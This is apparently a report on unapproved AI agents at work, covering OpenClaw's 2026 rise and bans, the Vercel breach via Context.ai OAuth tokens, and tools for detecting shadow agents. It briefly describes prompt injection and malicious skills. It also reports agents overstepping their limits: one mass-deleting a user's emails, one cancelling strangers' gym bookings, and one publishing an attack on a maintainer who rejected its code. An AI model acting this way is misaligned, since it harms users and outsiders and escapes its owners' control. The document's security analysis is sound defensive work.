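Johns Hopkins' *Does Contact Tracing Work?*, a 2021 review of the working paper, praised the design but questioned the size of the effect. Each infected person had only about three contacts for the tracers to reach. One late case could have caused 25 infections only if an implausible share of those contacts had been infected, reachable in time and willing to stay at home.

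Growth can account for some of the 25. If each infected person infects 1.3 others and this takes five days, one extra infection leads to about 24 infections over six weeks. On that assumption, Fetzer and Graeber's main estimate still requires about one extra infection at the start for every late case.

Findlater, Pierotti and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating the impact on health outcomes of an event that resulted in a delay*, found nothing close to that. They had the records of the affected people, which Fetzer and Graeber did not. They compared 15,285 people whose cases went missing with 43,742 who tested positive at about the same time but whose cases did not go missing. They followed the contacts of both groups, and the contacts of any contacts who became infected.

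Because of the error, tracing typically finished six days after the test instead of three. Among the contacts of infected contacts, where the delay should have mattered most, 7.9% of those outside the household caught the virus in the delayed group, compared with 5.9% in the comparison group. The rate within households was no higher, perhaps because people who live together infect each other before a tracer calls. Findlater and colleagues found no significant difference in hospital admissions or deaths.

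A rough calculation shows how far apart the two studies are. The higher infection rates outside households amount to about 90 extra infections across both rounds of contacts. If those had multiplied at the rate assumed above, they would have become about 2,000 by early November, which is about one-sixtieth of Fetzer and Graeber's cautious estimate.

Findlater and colleagues surely missed some infections. They could follow only the contacts that people reported, and the tracers never finished working with about half of those. Deaths were also too rare to show a small difference, with ten among the 34,047 direct contacts in the delayed group.

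The error may have affected the comparison group too. Fetzer and Graeber found that the share of identified contacts whom tracers reached within a day fell from more than 80% before the error to just above 60% around the time the backlog arrived, and took weeks to recover. If the backlog slowed tracing for everyone, comparing delayed with undelayed cases would miss that part of the harm. Most of the researchers who made this comparison worked for the UK Health Security Agency, which succeeded Public Health England and had some interest in a reassuring answer.

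The district comparison has a more serious weakness. M counts late cases per person, so a district where infections surged in the last week of September would have a high M even if the error had affected every district equally. That district would also have had more infections in October with or without the error. Fetzer and Graeber controlled for the state of each local epidemic, but mostly as it stood before 20 September. They got similar results when they used the share of cases that were late instead of the number, but they say this measure is biased upward in districts with few cases.

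Findlater and colleagues' study is the more convincing of the two on the size of the harm, because it follows the people the error affected. The delay probably caused some extra infections outside households, but far fewer than 125,000, and nobody knows whether it caused any deaths. A 2025 review of British Covid measures, *Effectiveness of non-pharmaceutical interventions as implemented in the UK during the COVID-19 pandemic*, is consistent with this. It rated one natural experiment on the tracing failure as high quality and "not suggestive" of an effect, and judged the overall evidence on contact tracing inconclusive.

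### Known tools with unnoticed faults

JPMorgan came to depend on its spreadsheets before anyone had finished them. Once the bank was using the new VaR to enforce its limits, automating the calculation meant more work to produce a number that the office already liked. Public Health England's files failed without anyone neglecting a promise. Their row limit did no harm while there were few cases, but it began to matter as the epidemic grew, when contact tracers most needed the data.

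In both cases the wrong output looked normal, and an agent can fail in the same way. Suppose the accounts clerk's script could list only the first 100 files in a folder. It would work in a month with 90 invoices. In a month with 140, the agent would remind only the late payers among the first 100, and the clerk would see the sent emails and assume the job was done. Comparing the number of invoices in the folder with the number the agent checked would expose the fault, as comparing the number of cases going into Public Health England's process with the number coming out would have done.

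JPMorgan's reviewers had examined the model, and Public Health England's files were part of an official process, so neither case is evidence about hidden tools. An inventory could have listed both the model and the files without preventing either failure. An employer that found and registered every shadow agent would still have to check whether the agents worked.

Knowing about their tools did help the organizations with the repairs. JPMorgan could go back to an older model and recalculate the quarter. Public Health England knew which files had lost cases and passed on all 15,841 within hours.

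## OpenClaw on work computers in 2026

Employees could install OpenClaw on a work laptop without any manager knowing, whereas JPMorgan and Public Health England knew about the tools that failed them. OpenClaw is a free, open-source AI agent that the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger first published in November 2025. It runs on the user's own computer and takes orders through messaging apps such as WhatsApp and Telegram. It was called Clawdbot until 27 January 2026, when Steinberger renamed it Moltbot after trademark complaints from Anthropic. He renamed it OpenClaw three days later, so early accounts use all three names. By 2 March it had about 247,000 stars on GitHub, the code-sharing site, where stars work like bookmarks and show interest rather than use.

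### The parts of OpenClaw

OpenClaw's central part is the gateway, a program that runs in the background on the user's machine. According to *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026), which analyzed the code as of February, the gateway combines each message from a chat app with the chat history, the agent's skills and a list of permitted tools, and sends all of this to a language model. OpenClaw then carries out the actions specified in the model's response. This is the same loop as in the accounts clerk's script, but OpenClaw can also write code and run programs.

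OpenClaw's model usually runs on another computer. Users can connect OpenClaw to Claude, GPT or DeepSeek through an API, or to a model on their own machine. With a cloud model, the text of every file the agent reads goes to the model's provider. Infosecurity Magazine's *What CISOs Should Know (And Do) About OpenClaw* describes local processing as attractive for privacy, which is true only if the model is also local.

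OpenClaw also keeps credentials on the computer. According to OpenClaw's *Secrets, storage, and logs*, its folder can hold logins for chat apps, keys for the model provider and OAuth tokens for MCP servers, as well as transcripts containing private messages and file contents. The Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, found that OpenClaw stored credentials unencrypted. An employer who knows about the folder has a much better record in the transcripts than the clerk's script provided, but a thief who copies the folder gets both the transcripts and the credentials.

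Users extend the agent with skills, which are short instruction files, often with scripts attached. *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens* (2026) describes these skills and the agent's memory, a set of notes on disk that it reloads at the start of each conversation. A bad instruction saved in memory can affect the agent long after the original conversation.

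Most skills come from ClawHub, a public marketplace where anyone can upload one. *VeriGrey* (2026) notes that the second most downloaded skill there lets an agent search for and add other skills by itself. An employee who installs it may not know a month later what the agent can do. The stock of unapproved artifacts in Canale and Soulis's model could grow this way without a person's involvement.

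### One employee, one afternoon

Setup takes about five minutes, according to OpenClaw's *Getting started*. The user types one command. The installer looks for an existing Claude Code or Codex login or an API key, checks that it works and opens a control page in the browser. It then asks whether to keep OpenClaw running in the background.

The accounts clerk's script had four tools and access to one folder. If the clerk had installed OpenClaw instead, the agent would have started with access to the whole finance drive, including payroll, because OpenClaw by default runs commands on the machine without asking for approval. Its security documentation describes this default as intentional for a single trusted user.

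The clerk might spend the rest of the afternoon connecting the agent to the work mailbox, a browser already signed in to the payments system, and a private Telegram account. The clerk could then text the agent from the train to ask for last month's overdue invoices. The agent would send them to the clerk's phone through a service that the employer neither runs nor monitors.

A clerk can set up OpenClaw without the employer's approval, as long as the work laptop allows new software. OpenClaw requires Node.js, a free program that runs JavaScript code. An employer that lets staff run only approved programs might stop the clerk by leaving Node.js off the list, but it would have a harder time stopping developers, who often need Node.js for their work.

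The same documentation describes a much safer way for a company team to use OpenClaw, which is to run it on a dedicated machine with accounts created for the agent. It warns against mixing personal and company identities, which the clerk did. It also assumes that one trusted person controls each gateway. The clerk is the only person who gives this agent orders, but anyone who emails the clerk could attempt a prompt injection.

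OpenClaw's lack of restrictions attracted many users. Ben Seri of the security company Zafran told Fortune (2026) that OpenClaw's only rule "is that it has no rules".

### The first warnings at work

The best first-hand accounts come from a February report by WIRED, which Slashdot's *OpenClaw Security Fears Lead Meta, Other AI Firms To Restrict Its Use* quotes at length. Jason Grad runs Massive, a company that sells internet proxy tools. On 26 January he wrote to its 20 employees that Clawdbot was unvetted and high-risk, and told them to keep it off company hardware and away from work-linked accounts. He says none of them had installed it by then. He was right to include accounts, because an agent on an employee's home computer can do as much with a work mailbox as one on a company computer.

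Three days later, an employee of the software company Valere posted about OpenClaw in an internal channel for new technology. The company's president quickly replied that OpenClaw was strictly banned. Guy Pistone, Valere's chief executive, feared that an agent on a developer's machine could get into the company's cloud services and its clients' code and credit card information. He also worried that OpenClaw was good at cleaning up traces of what it had done.

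Pistone allowed a test a week later. Valere's researchers ran OpenClaw on an employee's old computer and looked for flaws and ways to fix them. They advised limiting who could give the agent orders and putting a password on its control page before connecting it to the internet. They also concluded that users must accept that the agent can be tricked. Pistone gave a team 60 days to find out whether OpenClaw could be made safe enough for a business.

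A Meta executive, who spoke anonymously, said he had warned his team that anyone who put OpenClaw on their usual work laptop could be fired. The OECD's *OpenClaw AI Agent Faces Security Vulnerabilities and Corporate Bans* (2026), an AI-generated summary of news reports, lists Meta among the companies that banned the software, although the executive had described only an order to his own team about their usual work laptops.

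None of these three employers reported finding an unapproved installation, and the Valere employee had raised the tool openly in the channel meant for that. But Permiso, a security company, reported on 2 February that employees were running OpenClaw without authorization at 22% of monitored organizations. Diana Kelley of Noma Security, another security company, cited the figure to Infosecurity Magazine.

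That figure is the closest thing to a count of shadow agents for a single product, and it came a week after Grad's warning. But organizations that pay for monitoring are not typical, and a company of 10,000 people counts toward the 22% if a single developer tries OpenClaw. The figure is also hard to reconcile with the Australian interviews, which found no shadow agents even though they continued until April, well after OpenClaw had become popular.

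### Government warnings and restrictions

The South Korean internet companies Naver, Kakao and Danggeun had banned OpenClaw by early February, according to the OECD's *Korean IT Firms Ban OpenClaw AI Agent Over Security Risks* (2026). This summary, also AI-generated, mentions government warnings but gives no details.

China's response is much better documented. CGTN (2026) reported that on 5 February the industry ministry's vulnerability database warned that OpenClaw was at high risk of attacks and data leaks under default or improper settings. The ministry told organizations to check which of their installations the public internet could reach and to tighten identity checks and access controls, according to Channel Africa's *China warns of security risks linked to OpenClaw open-source AI agent*, but the warning was not a ban.

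The warnings became stronger in March. On March 10, China's national cyber emergency team called OpenClaw's default security settings "extremely fragile" (Jiang, 2026, *China warns of security risks in popular AI agent OpenClaw*). The team also noted that the country's big cloud platforms all offered OpenClaw with one click. A day later, the ministry's database published six dos and six don'ts for several uses, including office work and financial trading. Caixin's *Tech Brief (March 12)* (2026) lists some of them, such as installing official updates and giving the agent no more access than it needs.

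That month the authorities also restricted OpenClaw at banks, state agencies and state-owned enterprises, and some of these told staff not to install it on office devices. Other parts of the Chinese state were encouraging people to use it. Several local governments announced support for an OpenClaw industry, and a research center under Shenzhen's health commission organized a training session that thousands of people attended.

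ThaiCERT, Thailand's government cyber agency, warned users about OpenClaw's hidden risks on 25 February in *OpenClaw* (2026). Its second notice, *Warning for OpenClaw Users* (2026), passed on the Chinese emergency team's concern that attackers could access confidential business data and passwords, so the two countries' March warnings amount to one assessment.

### Security flaws and malicious skills

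Researchers sent OpenClaw 1,309 vulnerability reports between 10 January and 30 April, according to a post by Steinberger on the project's blog. The project published 535 of them and closed 746 as invalid. It closed 95 of the 109 that researchers had labeled critical. Steinberger blames the incentives, saying that researchers gain prestige by finding a flaw in the world's most-watched agent. He also says many reports only described the agent doing what its owner had set it up to do.

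He has a point, but "invalid" here means invalid under OpenClaw's own rules. According to the OpenClaw documentation, the maintainers usually close without action any report of an attack that relies on prompt injection alone. If an email tricks the clerk's agent into sending out the payroll file, the file has leaked whether or not the maintainers would count that as a bug. The 535 published reports alone are a lot, at nearly five a day. The real bugs that Steinberger says the project fixed include faulty login checks, ways out of the sandbox (an isolated area that limits what the agent can access) and mistakes in how the software asked for approval.

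Some of the danger came from how people set up the software. Krebs on Security (2026) reported a warning from Jamieson O'Reilly, founder of the security company DVULN, that users had left OpenClaw's control page open to the internet. Muncaster (2026), in *Agentic Threats*, cites a count of more than 135,000 exposed installations worldwide, 35% of them judged vulnerable. The count includes both hobbyists' home computers and company machines, so it doesn't measure how many employers were at risk. Muncaster also describes a flaw that could have let a malicious website take control of an agent running on a visitor's computer.

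Researchers identified more than 820 malicious skills out of roughly 10,700 on ClawHub, or nearly 8%, Kelley told Infosecurity Magazine. Some secretly recorded what the user typed or stole passwords. Malicious skills could make up a much lower or higher share of the skills that people installed. O'Reilly showed that download counts are unreliable by publishing a booby-trapped skill as a demonstration, inflating its popularity and watching many users download it.

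### What harm OpenClaw has done

The best-known demonstration is a February paper, "Agents of Chaos". Twenty researchers attacked six OpenClaw agents for two weeks and found failures that Steinberger himself calls ugly. He objects that the researchers gave the agents administrator rights and broad command-line access, with guardrails disabled and no sandbox, and then presented the results as what ordinary users get.

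The objection is right about administrator rights, which ordinary users don't normally give the agent. But the agent runs commands without approval by default, according to its documentation, and even the version released in August left the sandbox off unless the user enabled it. An employee who accepts the defaults is closer to the researchers' setup than Steinberger suggests.

Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI safety, described on X how her OpenClaw agent began deleting emails in bulk from her inbox. Krebs on Security quotes her saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer it was on. Yue knew about the agent and where it was running, but an IT department that had never heard of it would have needed far longer to stop it.

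Muncaster also reports that security experts found the first live case of an infostealer, a type of malware that copies passwords and other private data, stealing data from an OpenClaw installation. He does not connect the case to an employer.

Two other incidents harmed outsiders. In February, Scott Shambaugh, who helps maintain the charting software matplotlib, rejected a code contribution from an agent that was apparently running on OpenClaw. Willison (2026) recounts that the agent then published a blog post attacking him. In August, an OpenClaw agent was trying to move its user up the waiting list on an Australian gym's booking site. It found that it could cancel other people's places, and it canceled the one held by the person at the front. Willison quotes the agent's message telling its user that he had moved from fourth to third. As far as these accounts show, neither agent was working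 for an employer, but a company whose employee ran such an agent from a work account could have had to answer for what it did.

Two statements come closer to claiming harm at work. China's emergency team said improper use had "already caused some serious security risks", according to Yicai's *Chinese Regulator Flags Security Risks Posed by OpenClaw*, and the OECD's summary on South Korea refers to incidents of data exposure. Neither identifies a victim or describes a loss. These accounts therefore document harm to users and strangers, and many ways an employer could be harmed, but no loss at a named employer. This is weak evidence that employers were not harmed, because a company has little reason to publicize such a loss and, if the agent was a shadow agent, may not know what caused it.

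### What changed by late 2026

Steinberger responded to the early criticism partly by recruiting one of the critics, O'Reilly, whom he introduced as the project's security representative on 4 February. Three days later, the project announced that VirusTotal, Google's malware-scanning service, would help it check skills. On 14 February, Steinberger announced that he was joining OpenAI and that a new nonprofit foundation would take over OpenClaw.

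By May, OpenClaw's security plan included attaching scan results to each add-on version on ClawHub and blocking downloads of malicious versions. Users could still install add-ons from elsewhere. Of the roughly 700 moderation issues that the team closed in one month, about 460 were appeals from authors whose add-ons the scanners had wrongly flagged.

According to the plan, asking for permission often fails because requests arrive faster than anyone can read them, and after a few minutes users switch them off to get on with their work. The developers were experimenting with asking only when a command didn't seem to fit the task. OpenClaw later added a mode that automatically reviews low-risk commands, but employees have to turn it on.

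Version 2.0 followed on 30 August. OpenClaw's announcement emphasized easier installation, including the option to use an existing ChatGPT or Claude subscription, and shared sessions in which colleagues could take over each other's work. The software had fewer security holes than in January, but more people could now install it, and it still didn't encrypt the passwords and keys it stored.

Companies that wanted to use OpenClaw more safely had new options. According to NVIDIA (2026), its NemoClaw keeps the model provider's key in the gateway, so the agent never receives it. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, had in February compared OpenClaw to a virus, but by May the company was testing its own OpenClaw-based product internally.

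In response, the foundation announced OpenClaw Enterprise on 29 September. *OpenClaw Enterprise* (Lin, 2026) describes a central system that lets a company manage its agents, keep trusted and untrusted work apart, and audit what the agents do. OpenAI started the project, and Red Hat and NVIDIA helped develop it. At the announcement it was ready only for internal pilots, with a finished version due later in the year. Red Hat and OpenAI were among the companies testing it. One OpenAI team's agent could find the cause of a broken build, write the fix and merge it into the code. This agent had far more power than the clerk's, but the company knew about it.

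A company version reduces the number of shadow agents only if employees switch to it. The original OpenClaw remained available, and the project kept updating it, releasing version 2026.11.8 in November, according to TechSpot.

### Whether bans reduced use

Lin writes that IT departments in most organizations ban agents like OpenClaw by default, and that use of always-on agents remains limited almost a year after the launch. He bases this on feedback from organizations and gives no numbers. He is also introducing a product meant to get those bans lifted, so he has some reason to emphasize them. If both claims are true, the bans may have kept use down, but use might have stayed low anyway because many employees have no task that seems worth the trouble or have read about the deleted inbox.

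The cases in WIRED's report don't show whether bans reduce use either. Grad warned his staff before anyone had installed the software, so there was no use to reduce, and Valere made its exception for researchers after a week. The security specialists who spoke to Infosecurity Magazine all argued against a general ban, and one predicted that it would only lead employees to hide their agents. That is plausible, but it is only a prediction, and several of the specialists work for companies that sell ways to manage agents.

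An employer could test the effect of a ban by counting OpenClaw installations on its computers before and after, ideally comparing the results with those of a similar company that had no ban. The count would still miss an employee who responded by moving the agent to a home computer and leaving it connected to the work mailbox.

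## The 2026 Vercel breach and an employee's connected AI service

Unlike the OpenClaw incidents, the Vercel breach harmed a named employer and its customers. Vercel is a web hosting company best known for Next.js, a framework for building websites. In April 2026 it disclosed that an intruder had entered its internal systems and read credentials belonging to some of its customers. The intruder got in through an AI service that an employee had connected to a work account.

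The service, AI Office Suite, came from Context.ai, a small start-up. According to Context.ai's *Security Incident Response Statement* (2026), it launched in June 2025 as a self-serve consumer product whose AI agents helped people make presentations, documents and spreadsheets. Users could also let the agents act in their other applications. At least one Vercel employee signed up with a work account and granted "Allow All" permissions, although Vercel was not a Context.ai customer. Vercel's chief executive, Guillermo Rauch, described Context.ai as a Vercel customer in a post quoted by The Stack.

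It is unclear whether anyone at Vercel had approved the employee's use of the service, as The Hacker News (2026) noted that month. *Vercel Context.ai OAuth Breach 2026* (Choda, 2026) treats it as unapproved. Vercel's settings evidently let the employee connect the service, but that doesn't mean anyone approved it. Unless an approval comes to light, this looks like a shadow agent, though neither company has said whether the employee used the agents or what for.

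### From one employee's account to customers' keys

The employee's OAuth grant gave Context.ai a token for the account. According to Trend Micro's *The Vercel Breach* (2026), a thief who copies such a token may be able to use it without passing a second login step, and the token can still work after a password change.

The two companies' statements are consistent, but each mainly covers its own part. Vercel (2026) traces the incident to Context.ai, while Context.ai points to Vercel's settings. Vercel declined to answer questions from the news site CyberScoop. The headline of CyberScoop's report, *Vercel’s security breach started with malware disguised as Roblox cheats*, came from an outside explanation of the first step in Hudson Rock's *Vercel Breach Linked to Infostealer Infection at Context.ai* (2026). Hudson Rock is a company that collects and analyzes data stolen by malware.

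| Date | Event | Who confirmed or reported it |
|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | Context.ai launches the AI Office Suite | Context.ai's statement |
| Not published | A Vercel employee signs up with a work account and allows all permissions | Context.ai's statement; Vercel confirms only that an employee used the tool |
| February 2026 | Malware steals work logins from a Context.ai employee's computer | Outside researchers only: Hudson Rock |
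| March 2026 | Context.ai detects and stops an intrusion into its cloud systems and tells one customer | Context.ai's statement |
| Before Context.ai shut those systems down | The intruder takes users' OAuth tokens | Context.ai's statement, as "likely" |
| Not published | The intruder uses one token to get into Vercel's Google Workspace | Context.ai's statement, as what "appears" to have happened |
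| Not published | The intruder takes over the employee's Google account, enters Vercel's systems and reads customers' variables | Vercel |
| 10 April 2026 | OpenAI warns a Vercel customer that an API key has leaked | One customer's account, in Trend Micro |
| 19 April 2026 | Vercel discloses the breach and Context.ai publishes its statement | Both companies |
| 22 April 2026 | Vercel reports a small number of additional affected accounts | Vercel |
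| 16 October 2026 | Vercel completes its repairs and closes the incident | Vercel |

Vercel has not explained how the intruder got from the employee's Google account into its systems. Trend Micro suggests several possibilities, including passwords found in email or shared files, a single login that opened both systems, and another connected tool. Its timeline places the break-in to the Google account in March, but neither company's statement gives a date.

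Once inside, the intruder read environment variables, the settings a customer's website needs to run, such as database passwords and API keys. Customers could mark a variable as "sensitive", which prevented anyone from reading it back. If they didn't, Vercel's systems could decrypt it, and so could an intruder with enough access to those systems. Trend Micro describes the unmarked variables as unencrypted, but also quotes Rauch as saying that Vercel encrypted everything it stored. The discrepancy made little difference to customers, because the intruder could read the values either way.

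If an online shop kept the key to its payment service in an unmarked variable, the intruder could copy the key and use it from any computer without accessing Vercel again. Closing the shop's Vercel account wouldn't prevent this. The shop would have to cancel the key with the payment service, put a new one into Vercel and republish its website. Penligent's *Vercel Security Incident* (2026) explains that republishing is necessary because a running site keeps the old value. The shop would probably have other exposed keys too, since Trend Micro estimates that a single Vercel project commonly has 10 to 30 variables.

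Vercel could have limited this damage regardless of what happened at Context.ai. Forrester's *Game Over For Trust* reports that Vercel made "sensitive" the default for new variables after the breach, although customers can still turn that setting off. An inventory of AI services would not have helped with this part of the failure.

Vercel has said only that the breach affected a "limited subset" of customers. A seller using the name of ShinyHunters, a well-known criminal group, offered what was supposedly Vercel's data for $2 million and claimed to have source code and 580 employee records. The Hacker News (2026) reported that Vercel has not confirmed those claims and that a Google analyst thought the seller was probably an impostor. With help from GitHub, Microsoft and others, Vercel checked the code packages it publishes for other developers and found no tampering.

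### The employee's consent

The employee could have prevented the breach by refusing the permissions or trying the product with a personal account and no work files. Context.ai could have made the choice less dangerous by requesting fewer permissions. Forrester points out that people who click "allow all" are making a security decision, but to them it feels like an obvious way to get more done. It seems unreasonable to rely on an employee who is trying to finish a presentation to foresee a theft from the supplier's servers months later.

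An inventory could have let Vercel revoke the AI service's access, though it would not have stopped the employee from granting it. An administrator would have had to regularly compare the services connected to staff accounts with the approved list and ask about any that weren't on it. The administrator had at most about nine months to do so, from the product's launch to the intrusion that Context.ai detected in March.

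SpecterOps' *The Vercel Breach Explains Why Identity Attack Path Management Can’t Wait* (2026) argues that the broad consent gets too much attention and that the whole chain of access matters more. SpecterOps has a commercial interest in that view, but it has a point, because one employee's office account should not lead to customers' database passwords, whoever gets into it. Still, a token limited to a folder of presentations would have given the intruder much less to start with.

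### Vercel's setting

Vercel's simplest way to prevent the breach was to restrict which outside apps employees could connect to their Google Workspace accounts. According to Penligent, Google lets a Workspace administrator block an outside app, limit it to certain data or mark it as trusted, and review staff requests to connect one. Forrester says that denying permissions to outside apps by default would have prevented the employee from granting them.

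Context.ai wrote that Vercel's settings "appear to have allowed" the broad grant. Context.ai had a reason to shift some of the blame to Vercel, but its inference is hard to dispute because a blocked app could not have obtained a working token.

Blocking by default doesn't require an inventory, because it also stops services the administrator has never heard of. It can help build one, since the administrator learns from each approval request who wants which service. But employees have to wait for approval, and one who can't connect a service might upload work files to it from a personal account instead. That would still be shadow AI, and a thief could still get the uploaded files, but not a token for the company's Google Workspace.

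### The tokens Context.ai held

Only Context.ai could have protected the tokens on its systems. It has not said how it stored them or how the intruder got in. After the incident, it added encryption, monitoring and stricter separation to its remaining cloud environment, but these changes don't show what protection the other environment had.

According to Hudson Rock, a Context.ai employee looking for cheats for the online game Roblox downloaded Lumma Stealer, a common infostealer. The malware took logins for Google Workspace and several developer services. Hudson Rock calls it "highly probable" that the attack started there, because its database shows no other such infection at Context.ai. That is suggestive, but the attackers could have got in by a method that left no trace in a database of stolen data. Trend Micro labels the infection "confirmed" and lists Context.ai's statement among its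 sources, although the statement doesn't mention malware. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* (2026) is more careful and calls the link between the infection and the break-in unconfirmed.

Hudson Rock also says it had the stolen logins more than a month before the breach became public, and that canceling them immediately would have prevented the whole attack. The company sells warnings about stolen logins, and its claim about prevention holds only if it is right about how the break-in happened.

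At best, an inventory at Vercel would have prompted someone to assess Context.ai before giving it a token, but it could not have made Context.ai's servers safer. Many employers would have skipped that assessment for a service they weren't paying for, which is why Forrester advises them to rank outside apps by how much access they have rather than by how much they cost.

### The delay before users knew

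Context.ai stopped the intrusion in March, hired the security company CrowdStrike, told one customer it had identified as affected, and closed the environment that ran the consumer product. It began telling the other affected users on 19 April, after Vercel gave it information about the token. Those users waited 19 to 49 days, depending on when in March Context.ai found the intruder.

Context.ai says it didn't know in March that the intruder had probably taken tokens. But it knew someone had broken into the systems behind a product that connected to people's other accounts, so the cautious response would have been to cancel every token and warn every user. Shutting down the servers wasn't enough, because a copied token can still work without them. Penligent reports that Context.ai also took down its OAuth application, but gives no date.

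An inventory of connected services would have been most useful here, provided that a warning came. An administrator could have found Context.ai on it and revoked the access within minutes. Without an inventory, a warning might have gone only to the employee, since Vercel was not a customer of Context.ai, and the outcome would have depended on whether the employee passed it on. Nobody has published the date when the intruder first used the token, so even a prompt warning might have come too late.

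Google removed Context.ai's browser extension from its Chrome store on 27 March, according to Jaime Blasco of the security company Nudge Security, quoted in The Hacker News. The extension had its own permission to read users' Google Drive files. Its removal was the one public hint, but Blasco doesn't give Google's reason, so an employer who noticed it would have had grounds to ask questions but no proof of a theft.

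Vercel's customers may also have waited to learn of the breach. The customer who heard from OpenAI on 10 April said the leaked key had only ever existed on Vercel. If so, someone had already taken it nine days before Vercel announced the breach. Trend Micro cautions that this is one person's report and doesn't prove that Vercel knew about the breach at the time.

Vercel said the theft could affect hundreds of users across many organizations. On 19 April, it published the identifier of Context.ai's OAuth application. Google Workspace administrators at other organizations could search for the identifier to see whether any employee had connected the service, even if they had never kept an inventory of connected services.

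### The part played by AI and by the missing approval

Nobody has reported that Context.ai's agent deleted files, fell for a prompt injection or did anything else wrong. The intruder used the agent's standing permission and didn't need the agent to be running. A calendar app with the same access would have been just as useful to the intruder. Blasco said that the attack required no new AI technique.

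He also argued that agents make such thefts worse, because agent services collect broad permissions from many customers and often belong to young companies without mature security. That seems right, since an agent that works across someone's email, files and calendar needs access to all three, while most ordinary apps can manage with less. Rauch strongly suspected that AI helped the intruder, because the attacker moved so quickly, but Vercel has published no evidence that would distinguish an AI-assisted attacker from one with good scripts and a thorough knowledge of the company's systems.

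Approval alone would not have made the token safe. In August 2025, attackers stole OAuth tokens for Drift, a chat tool from Salesloft, and used them to access customers' Salesforce data and Google Workspace, according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Security Orgs Now Publicizing Impact Beyond Salesloft-Salesforce Integrations*. Choda notes that Drift, unlike the Context.ai service, was a sanctioned integration, so its customers' approval had not protected them from a theft at the supplier.

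Klue, which sells information about competitors to sales teams, later lost its customers' tokens through an old credential that still worked, according to VPN Central's *Salesforce Disables Klue Battlecards App After OAuth Token Abuse*. Salesforce disabled Klue's connection in response. Customers who had listed Klue as a supplier could at least expect it to contact them, while Vercel had no reason to expect that from Context.ai.

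## Finding unapproved agents: a detector tested, and the commercial tools

Vercel could have found Context.ai through a list of OAuth grants, but such a list would not show the accounts clerk's script, which needs no grant. No single record covers every kind of shadow agent, so an employer looking for them has to combine several.

### Where an employer can look

Network logs are a common place to start. In the State University of New York's procedure, *AI Usage Discovery Process with Cloudflare ZTNA and CrowdStrike Exposure Management* (2026), the administrator opens a dashboard of network traffic, filters it for the application types "Artificial Intelligence" and "MCP Servers", and identifies the users. The dashboard covers the last 24 hours by default, so a Thursday search with that setting would miss the clerk's Monday run.

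These tools compare traffic with a catalog. Microsoft's version lists more than 31,000 applications and can't discover one that isn't listed, according to Canale and Soulis. Even a match shows only that the clerk's laptop contacted a model provider. The log doesn't record which program made the contact, so an approved application and an unapproved script look the same if they use the same provider. Laptops also spend much of their time outside the company network, and a model that runs on the laptop produces no outside traffic.

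Encryption hides the content of traffic, but the size and timing of the packets can still reveal a lot. Canale and Soulis cite one system that could usually identify which agent had produced a traffic recording, and another that inferred the topic of 53% of an AI assistant's responses. To use such methods, an employer would have to capture the traffic and train a model to interpret it. The employer would also come uncomfortably close to reading what its staff had asked.

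A software inventory lists the programs installed on each computer. It would show Claude Desktop on a laptop where nobody had approved it, but not whether anyone used it. The clerk's script has no installer, so the only related entry would be Python, the language it runs in. Many harmless programs also use Python.

Some employers keep continuous endpoint records, which log each program as it starts, the connections it opens and, if this is turned on, the domain names it looks up. An analyst could search these records for any program that looked up a model provider's domain and then opened a command line. This would catch a script that ran for five seconds, which an hourly scan would probably miss. The drawback is the amount of data to store and search. Canale and Soulis consider these records a good complement to their detector but did not test them.

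The list of OAuth grants shows which outside services employees have connected to their work accounts, from any computer. It can therefore reveal an agent on a home computer if the agent got into the work mailbox through a grant. But an agent looks the same in the list as a calendar app with the same permissions, so the administrator has to find out what each service does.

An agent-building platform's own registry is the most complete record of the agents made there. Microsoft shows administrators who published each agent in their company's account and who owns it. Microsoft says its Agent Map can also filter for agents without an owner. This should help an employer find agents that kept running after their makers left.

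| Record | The clerk's script | Desktop agent on a work laptop | Agent made in the office suite | Outside service with an OAuth grant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network logs | Contact with a model provider | Contact with a model provider | No | Perhaps the visit to sign up |
| Software inventory | No | Yes | No | No |
| Continuous endpoint records | Yes, if someone searches for it | Yes | No | No |
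| List of OAuth grants | No | Only accounts connected by a grant | Sometimes | Yes |
| Platform registry | No | No | Yes | No |

The script is the hardest of the four to find. Two of the five records contain some trace of it, and someone has to interpret the trace in both.

### Microsoft's registry and local-agent discovery

Microsoft sells both a registry and a tool that looks for agents on computers. The registry is part of Agent 365. According to Microsoft (2026), organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 by mid-November. The registry can import agents from other companies' platforms, such as Salesforce and Amazon Bedrock, along with details of their owners and tools. On some platforms it also records what people asked an agent to do and whether the agent succeeded.

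The 50 million figure doesn't help count shadow agents, because it doesn't separate approved agents from unapproved ones and it leaves out any agent that no administrator or connected system has recorded.

The second tool, local-agent discovery, looks for particular products. Microsoft defines a local agent as a combination of a user, a device and an agent type, so Claude Code counts once even if an employee runs it in 15 project folders. The clerk's script isn't one of the listed agent types. Canale and Soulis found no mechanism in the vendor's documentation for discovering agents that aren't products.

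Microsoft has quickly expanded the list of agents it can find. When Microsoft (2026) launched Agent 365 in May, it could find only OpenClaw. By June, it could find more than 20 agents on Windows and macOS. The discovery feature left preview at the end of October, according to Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026). In November, it could find 60 agents, soon to be 65, according to ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026), which summarizes a report by the news site Dark Reading.

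An administrator may see far fewer than 60, because Microsoft shows the results in several places. In August, the shadow AI page covered seven agents (Microsoft, 2026). Another page covers what Microsoft calls local agents. *Manage And Monitor 40 Local AI Agents In Microsoft 365 Admin Centre* (Nair, 2026) lists only 23 of them, despite its title. An administrator who finds nothing on one page should therefore check the others and confirm which products each page covers.

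Nair describes local agents as tools that developers deliberately choose, and shadow AI as applications the organization doesn't know about. But Microsoft's pages sort agents by product, so Claude Code is on the page for local agents even if a developer installed it against company policy, and OpenClaw is on the page for shadow AI even if the company approved it. Somebody has to compare both pages with the organization's approvals.

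According to Microsoft, its tool records the user, the device, the date it first saw the agent and any MCP servers it detects for each agent it finds. It also records whether the agent approves its own actions automatically, which is probably the most useful detail for deciding which agents to check first. Administrators can also search for agents on the computers of people with access to sensitive data. This search reflects the employee's access, which may be far broader than the agent's. In June, the tool didn't raise an alert when it discovered an agent, so an agent could go unnoticed until somebody checked the list.

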